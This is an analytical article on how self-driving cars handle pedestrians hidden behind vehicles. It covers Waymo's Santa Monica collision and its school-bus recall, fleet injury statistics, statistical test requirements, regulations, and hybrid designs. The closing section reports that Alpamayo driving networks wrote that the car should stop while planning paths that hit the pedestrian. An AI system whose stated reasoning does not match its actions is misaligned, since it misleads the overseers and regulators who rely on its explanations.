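A person who reacted as slowly as the model driver but approached at 12 mph would therefore have hit the girl more gently than Waymo's car did. That driver might well have missed her, because the car would have reached her about 0.2 seconds later than Waymo's did, and a child running at 3 metres a second covers 0.6 metres in that time. She had come from the left and had almost crossed in front of Waymo's car when its right side hit her.

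Waymo's claim may be correct, but it is about reaction and doesn't address whether either driver should have been going 17 mph. The Robot Report notes that the claim is also hard for outsiders to check because Waymo hasn't released video of the collision. The NTSB has seen video, so its final report may settle some of these questions.

### Whether 17 mph was cautious

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects to the comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the right standard is a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks in view. He considers a child appearing from between cars at drop-off time an ordinary event, and NIEON doesn't test whether the car should have been more careful before she became visible. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that a careful driver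 might have taken a different route.

However, the car was going 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. This could be anticipatory slowing, and the lower speed clearly reduced the harm. By the calculation above, a car going 25 mph would have hit the girl at about 19 mph even with Waymo's reactions.

The car may also have been travelling at 17 mph simply because it had obeyed one speed limit and was speeding up towards the next. NTSB places the collision about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a neighbouring school zone where the limit was 15 mph. If the car braked for the last 3 metres, it had travelled about 9 metres since leaving that zone. A car that leaves at 15 mph and accelerates gently, at 0.7 m/s², reaches 17 mph in that distance. The car's speed over the whole block would help to distinguish these explanations, because a car that was accelerating as it passed the queue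 would not have been slowing for what the queue might hide.

That small increase in speed may have mattered. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. Waymo's car went from 17 to 6 mph, so the highest speed from which it could have stopped in the same distance is

*v* = √(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

This result doesn't depend on how hard the car braked, as long as it braked at the same constant rate in both cases. On these assumptions, a car that had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet would have stopped before reaching her.

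This evidence doesn't show that an ordinary human driver would have done better. In the simulator studies, many drivers didn't look for hidden pedestrians. Many parents may also drive down 24th Street faster than 17 mph. Waymo's car may have been more cautious than the typical driver there and still not cautious enough for the street.

### Stopped school buses

A stopped school bus is a much stronger clue than a parked van. Its flashing red lights and extended stop arm mean that children are getting on or off, and some may cross in front of the bus, where it hides them from other drivers. Drivers don't have to infer this danger themselves, because the law requires them to respond to the signals. In Texas, for example, they must stop and remain stopped while the bus displays them.

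A car can therefore protect a hidden child by following a written rule, without estimating where children might be, so stopping for a school bus isn't evidence of inference. A car that drives past the bus has failed at a simpler task than anticipating a child after seeing a ball.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a car in Atlanta steered around a stopped bus and passed close to students who were getting off. The Austin school district then listed 19 violations. In one, according to the district's letter, quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a car passed a bus "while the student was still in the road". *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the count had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta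 by late January 2026. Both districts had asked Waymo not to operate at pickup and drop-off times.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the fault in unusual detail:

- Waymo's engineers had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, a category that includes school buses.
- A new release, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
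- After that change, a car that was waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way. It then drove on to get out of the way.

These cars had often detected the bus and responded correctly at first. In the earliest known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the stop arm. The mistake came from combining a new prediction method with an old feature that had not caused this problem before. On 17 November, Waymo finished installing a correction that makes the cars prioritize waiting for the bus over keeping out of its way.

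The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. It also told NHTSA that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This would help if a child were in plain view, but one hidden in front of the bus might appear too late for the car to stop.

### After the recall

The violations continued after the fix. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, an entry in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents.

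The fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Even if the fix had halved the weekly rate, most incidents could still have come afterwards. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. But a citation depends on someone recording and reporting the violation, so the absence of citations is only indirect evidence that the cars now stop.

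One of the later incidents, in Austin on 12 January, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

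Five other vehicles also passed the same bus, so human drivers are evidently not reliable around school buses either. Waymo is confident that its cars do better than human drivers, while Koopman thinks the available data suggest that Waymo's cars may be about ten times worse. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many violations each committed.

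The Austin case also makes it harder to infer a car's abilities from its behaviour. The software stopped correctly, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. In other cases, a remote assistant could presumably correct a software mistake, and the public record would not show whether the software or the assistant had understood the scene.

### Injury rates across the fleet

The totals are much more favourable to Waymo than these individual cases. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and other researchers. In the first, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over 7.1 million driverless miles than expected from human benchmarks, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions.

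Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall. They were 90% lower than for people driving recent vehicles with modern driver-assistance features, so having newer cars doesn't fully explain the difference.

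Waymo claims a 92% reduction in crashes with pedestrians that cause injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as saying it has "twelve times fewer" such crashes, which is also a reduction of about 92%. Neither article gives a margin of error.

That margin could be wide. Crashes that injure pedestrians are rare, so even tens of millions of miles may contain only a few. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers would have had 25 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had two. The reduction would be 92%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 99%, even if the human figure were exact. This would still be strong evidence that the cars injure fewer pedestrians, but too little data to say much about the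 small share of those crashes that involve someone hidden behind a vehicle.

The published comparisons also cover only part of the fleet's driving. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, three times the distance in the larger study by Kusano and colleagues, and it passed 200 million in February 2026. The software also changes during that time, and an update can introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did.

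### Tesla's record

Tesla's record should be more informative than Waymo's about end-to-end driving, because Tesla relies more heavily on a single network. Waymo's system also includes the separate path checks described earlier and features that engineers designed, such as the one for priority vehicles in the recall filing, so we can't infer from its crash totals how well its networks would drive without them.

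But Tesla's figures come mostly from driving that people supervised. Axios reports that the insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and judged the Full Self-Driving software safe enough to justify a 50% cut in Lemonade's rates. An insurer loses money if it gets this wrong, so the decision is some evidence that the software and driver together are safe. At the time, however, customers using the software still had to watch the road and take over when necessary. If a driver sees a ball and brakes before the software responds, the safe trip doesn't show whether the software would have slowed.

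Drivers also choose when to use the software. If they switch it off near schools or on crowded streets, the miles it drives are easier than average, and even an unusually low crash rate could be misleading. Some drivers may instead use it mainly in heavy traffic, which would make its miles harder than average.

The complaints against Tesla are also hard to turn into a safety rate. According to BGR, 58 incident reports led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's self-driving technology. These reports justify an investigation, but their number can't be compared with Waymo's unless we know how far each fleet drove, how each company reports incidents and how often a human driver intervened.

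### Why crash totals can't isolate anticipation

Collision totals don't distinguish a car that avoids a crash mainly by reacting quickly from one that avoids it mainly by approaching slowly. In the Santa Monica calculation, a car with Waymo's quick braking would have stopped in time to avoid the child if it had been going just under 16 mph, and a car with the model driver's slower braking would have done so at just under 12 mph.

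Fast, attentive reactions could account for a large reduction in injuries without any anticipation. Kusano and colleagues report that NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when Waymo's researchers substituted it for the responding driver in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. The crashes were of many kinds, so the figure doesn't apply directly to hidden pedestrians. But NIEON did far better than the drivers it replaced, even though it responds only after something surprising happens. We would therefore expect a car whose driving is never impaired or distracted to have a low injury rate, even if it doesn't slow down beside parked vans.

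Several other explanations could produce the same totals. Each would require different data to test:

| Possible reason for fewer injuries | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Anticipatory slowing | Speed beside occluders when nobody appears |
| Faster reactions | Time from a person's first visible movement to the start of braking |
| Better sensors | How much sooner the car detects a person than a driver could see one |
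| Route choice | Share of miles on busy streets and near schools at drop-off time |
| Programmed rules | Behaviour in the same scenes with each rule switched off |

Even the types of crashes a fleet has aren't enough to establish whether its cars anticipate hidden hazards. A fleet may have few collisions with people who step out from behind vehicles because its cars slow in advance, or because they brake quickly, see over low vehicles or avoid streets with parked vans. Crash records also omit nearly all the occasions when a car passes a place that could hide someone, because few of them end in a crash. A car that passes 10,000 parked vans without slowing, and meets nobody, has the same crash record as one that slowed for all of them.

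Waymo could test for anticipation without waiting for another collision by comparing its cars' speeds on the same stretch of road at school drop-off time and on Sundays. Its cars presumably use streets like 24th Street at both times, with the same kinds of vehicles at the kerb but few children about on Sundays. Comparing speeds when the limit is the same and nobody has yet stepped out would provide a natural paired control. If the cars go no slower at drop-off time, they are not using the school run as a clue. If they do slow down, engineers would still need to check whether the networks learned this or someone wrote a rule for school hours.

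## What the evidence means for the reliability of end-to-end driving

A driving network can respond badly to hidden pedestrians and still have a good safety record, because people rarely emerge so close to a car that it can't stop in time. A poor score on a hidden-pedestrian test therefore doesn't show that the network's cars injure many people. Estimating injuries from the score also requires knowing how often the cars face this hazard.

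### From a test score to a collision rate

For one type of street, the rate of collisions with people who come out of hidden areas is

collisions per mile = *N* × *E* × *F*

Here *N* is the number of hidden areas the car passes per mile. *E* is the chance, on each pass, that someone emerges too close for a car at normal speed to stop. *F* is the chance that the car then hits that person. A car can lower *F* by slowing in advance.

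Suppose, with invented figures, that a car passes five hidden areas per mile and that *E* is one in ten million, as in the earlier calculation. Someone then emerges dangerously close once every 2 million miles. Suppose also that human drivers hit the person 30% of the time and an automated car 60% of the time, but that the automated car is never distracted and avoids most other crashes:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Automated car |
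|---|---|---|
| People emerging from hidden areas | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| All other crashes | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Total | 4.15 | 1.10 |

The automated car is twice as bad as human drivers with hidden hazards, but it has 73% fewer injury crashes overall. If the fleet expands to streets where people emerge from out of sight ten times as often, that advantage shrinks to 31%, even with the same software.

A low collision rate can also go undetected for a long time. After its closed-loop training, AutoVLA still hit the pedestrian in about 12% of simulated runs. At that rate, given the figures above, there would be one collision every 16 million miles, so a fleet would have a better-than-even chance of driving 10 million miles without one.

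Averages across all streets can mislead too. If streets near schools at drop-off time make up 1% of all passes, and someone is 100 times as likely to emerge there as elsewhere, they account for about half of the dangerous emergences. A developer should therefore calculate *N* × *E* × *F* for each type of street and add the results. The formula also counts a 6 mph impact the same as a 30 mph one, so a full estimate of risk would multiply each rate by the average harm per impact.

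### How much testing a claim needs

If a car fails in a fraction *f* of emergences, its chance of getting through *n* independent ones without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

To show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a car must handle about 30,000 emerging hazards without a failure. If it fails once, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of hazards, so it needs about 47,000 in total.

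Public roads can't supply 30,000 emergences, because at one every 2 million miles, that would take 60 billion miles of driving. Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles would have included about 100 emergences, so even a perfect record would only show that *F* is below about 3%.

Showing a low overall death rate takes less driving, but still a great deal. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets this target, or 600 million miles at an average of 20 mph. The target is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

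### When simulated trials count

Developers can simulate 30,000 cases of a hidden hazard emerging, but the trials support the reliability claim only if they are independent, realistic and representative of real driving.

Thousands of small variations on one street aren't independent. If developers run *m* trials in each scene, and the results within a scene have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of trials is roughly

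*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With 30,000 trials spread over 600 scenes and a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same scene, the effective number of trials is about 5,100. A perfect score would then show a failure rate below 1 in 1,700 rather than 1 in 10,000. If every trial in a scene had the same result, the 200 test events that Luo and colleagues built from 20 scenes would count as only 20.

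The simulator also has to reproduce the car's real failures. If it reproduces only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. Developers can estimate this share by staging the same scenes on a track, but they need more than the five track trials that each version of ReCogDrive had.

Finally, hidden road users in simulation should emerge at speeds, distances and frequencies similar to those on real streets, or developers should reweight the results to match. Tan and colleagues' method for ruling out impossible hidden road users could help. Their search for the most dangerous hidden vehicle is good for finding failures, but developers can't use its results to estimate a failure rate because the search selects unusually dangerous cases.

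Developers also shouldn't count trials they used for training or for choosing between versions of the software. A network may have learned those scenes, and the best version's score may be partly due to luck.

### What official tests and laws reward

Official requirements differ in how much credit they give for slowing before anyone appears:

| Test or rule | What it asks of the car | Credit for anticipatory slowing |
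|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP's hidden-child test | Brake for a child who emerges | Apparently none |
| EU regulation, general requirement | Show anticipatory behaviour around hidden pedestrians and cyclists | Yes, but with no set amount |
| EU regulation, emergency scenario | Hit a hidden pedestrian at least 20 km/h more slowly | Unclear |
| UK law | Be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Yes, if that driver would slow |
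| UN regulation | Perform at least as well as a competent driver | Depends on the manufacturer's comparison |

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests cars with a child-sized dummy that moves out at 5 km/h from behind two parked vehicles. Under its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the car approaches at set speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, by day and by night. The scenario is worth half of the five points for crossing pedestrians. It assesses automatic emergency braking, which the protocol defines as a response to detecting a likely collision. Because the test sets the approach speed, a car has no obvious way to earn points by approaching more slowly.

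Manufacturers predict how their cars will perform at each speed and impact position, and a laboratory checks a random sample. For the hidden child, the sample is normally ten runs, not counting those with added complications. Ten successes would rule out a failure rate above 26%, so the test can't establish that a car rarely fails, though it can compare braking systems. To test anticipation, Euro NCAP could give an automated car a speed limit instead of a set speed, then measure how fast it passes the parked vehicles when there is no child.

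The EU regulation is more explicit about anticipation, requiring "anticipatory behaviour" to reduce risk around "obstructed" pedestrians and cyclists, among others. But its more specific emergency scenario mainly concerns braking. The car must avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h, even when travelling at 60 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden, the car only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

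This scenario could create the wrong incentive, because the text doesn't specify the speed from which the reduction is measured. A car that approaches at 50 km/h and hits a child at 30 km/h meets the requirement. If the car instead slows to 25 km/h in advance and hits her at 10 km/h, it does much less harm, but it could fail because it has slowed by only 15 km/h since she appeared.

The regulation also defines unreasonable risk by comparing "the overall level of risk" with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The car in the example above could pass this test despite handling hidden hazards worse than people do, unless the authority compared those situations separately. A car must record events such as emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, but not its speed beside parked vehicles. A 2026 amendment, described in Connected Automated Driving's *New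 EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), mainly adds rules for automated parking.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This should be a higher standard than the average driver, who often fails to look for hidden pedestrians. If regulators consider what a careful driver would do before a hidden child appears, the standard rewards slowing down in advance. It mainly rewards braking if they compare the car only with a driver reacting to the child, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica collision.

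The UN regulation faces the same issue. A UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. It was expected to enter into force about a month after adoption, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but it is unclear whether it has.

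Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. They need results from simulations, track tests and real roads, and their simulators must meet credibility criteria. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the related global rules emphasised this approach rather than a single performance threshold.

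This flexibility leaves the treatment of hidden hazards largely to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and no method is presumed better than another. One manufacturer could compare its car with a driver who slows near schools, and another with a driver who only reacts quickly. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, also cautions against reading too much into approval. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

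### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies change different parts of the collision formula:

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted training data | *F* | Simulated collisions fell from 36% to 12% for AutoVLA and from 44% to 5% for ReCogDrive |
| A planner that limits speed near hidden areas | *F* and the harm of a collision | 98% to 100% of runs were safe at one simulated crossing |
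| Lidar | Mainly *F*, through earlier detection | Little evidence on hidden hazards specifically |
| Messages from other vehicles | *N*, by revealing what is hidden | Helps only where something can see the person and transmit |
| Restricted operating areas | *N* and *E* | Follows from the formula, if the riskiest places are known |

Targeted training is the best-supported way to teach networks to slow down, but even a 5% failure rate is 500 times the 1 in 10,000 used above. Much of the benefit also depends on developers anticipating which situations to include in the training.

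Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a speed-limiting planner and a learned system. They also tested TransFuser, an end-to-end network, at the crossing hidden by a parked truck. It was safe in 53%, 70% and 80% of runs in the three settings, while their risk-limited controller was safe in at least 98%. However, the controller used risk estimates made for this crossing, whereas TransFuser was a published model with no extra training for it. Even the car that held a steady speed and braked only for visible pedestrians was safe more often than TransFuser in all three settings, so TransFuser probably had more basic problems than a failure to anticipate.

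Extra sensors give only limited help with hidden hazards. Lidar can measure the distance to a child at night as soon as she emerges, but it can't detect her through the van. Another vehicle or a roadside camera with a clear view of her could send her position to the car, but Wang and colleagues note that such communication can't cover every hidden area. In Santa Monica, for example, someone would have had to equip the queuing cars or the school's cameras to send a warning.

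Restricting where and when cars operate is the surest way to reduce exposure, and it doesn't require the network to learn anything. In the earlier example, avoiding school streets at drop-off time would halve the number of dangerous emergences. EU approval already covers passenger and goods services only in predefined areas or on predefined routes. But people lose the service where they may want it, and some will drive instead, which moves part of the risk to human drivers.

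### One learned system or a hybrid

Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argues for a purely learned system. His argument is strongest for clues to hidden hazards, because engineers would struggle to write rules for every ball, dog lead and open car door. Hand-built parts can also cause failures, as in the Waymo recall over school buses.

Supporters of a hybrid, such as Waymo, give more weight to the consequences of rare errors. Wang and colleagues add that it is hard to guarantee the safety of a network whose workings are opaque. In principle, developers could add the risk limit described earlier to such a network. But the researchers tested it only on a controller that held a steady speed, so they haven't shown that it works well with an end-to-end network.

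A hybrid could also make a safety claim easier to test. Suppose the network fails to slow for 1 in 100 emerging hazards, and a separate speed limiter also fails for 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together for 1 in 10,000. Developers could support each 1-in-100 figure with about 300 failure-free trials, rather than running 30,000 on the whole system.

But the failures may not be independent. If the limiter gets its map of hidden areas from the same network, both fail when the network misses a van. Shared failures in 1 of every 1,000 emergences would raise the combined rate to about 1 in 900, even if each part did well in separate tests. The limiter therefore needs its own way to detect what blocks the view, and developers still have to test the two together.

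I think the evidence favours a hybrid of a neural network and a speed limiter for now. The limiter can handle parked vans, because the size of the hidden area and the stopping distance are measurable. The network is still needed to recognise that a ball makes the same van more dangerous, and the limiter should then be able to lower the speed further.

### What a written explanation is worth

Some VLAs write a reason before they produce a plan, but that text can't be taken as a description of what the car will do. The Alpamayo networks often wrote that the car should stop and then planned a path that would hit the pedestrian. This matters because a manufacturer might want to use the text in a safety case, where a sentence such as "I am slowing because a child may be behind the van" could look like direct evidence of inference.

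A network's sentence is informative about what the car did only if the network writes it much more often when the car acts accordingly. Suppose a network writes the sentence about the child on 90% of the passes where the car slows and on 85% of those where it doesn't. If the car slows on half of all passes, the sentence raises the probability that it slowed from 50% to only about 51%. The speed record would show directly whether it slowed.

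Even if the network's words always matched its actions, that wouldn't show that the reasoning caused the slowing. The network might slow beside every parked vehicle and have learned separately to write about children. To test this, developers could keep the images fixed, replace the reasoning with "The space behind the van is empty," and measure the change in speed. They could also use the flat trailer suggested earlier to check whether the warning and the slowing both disappear. When researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with an instruction to stop, the text had some influence on the plan, but far too little to guarantee a stop.

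The EU regulation already requires approval authorities to verify, through spot checks and tests, that a car has the design the manufacturer's documents describe. If a safety case relies on text that the car generates, the authority should also verify that changing the text changes how the car drives.
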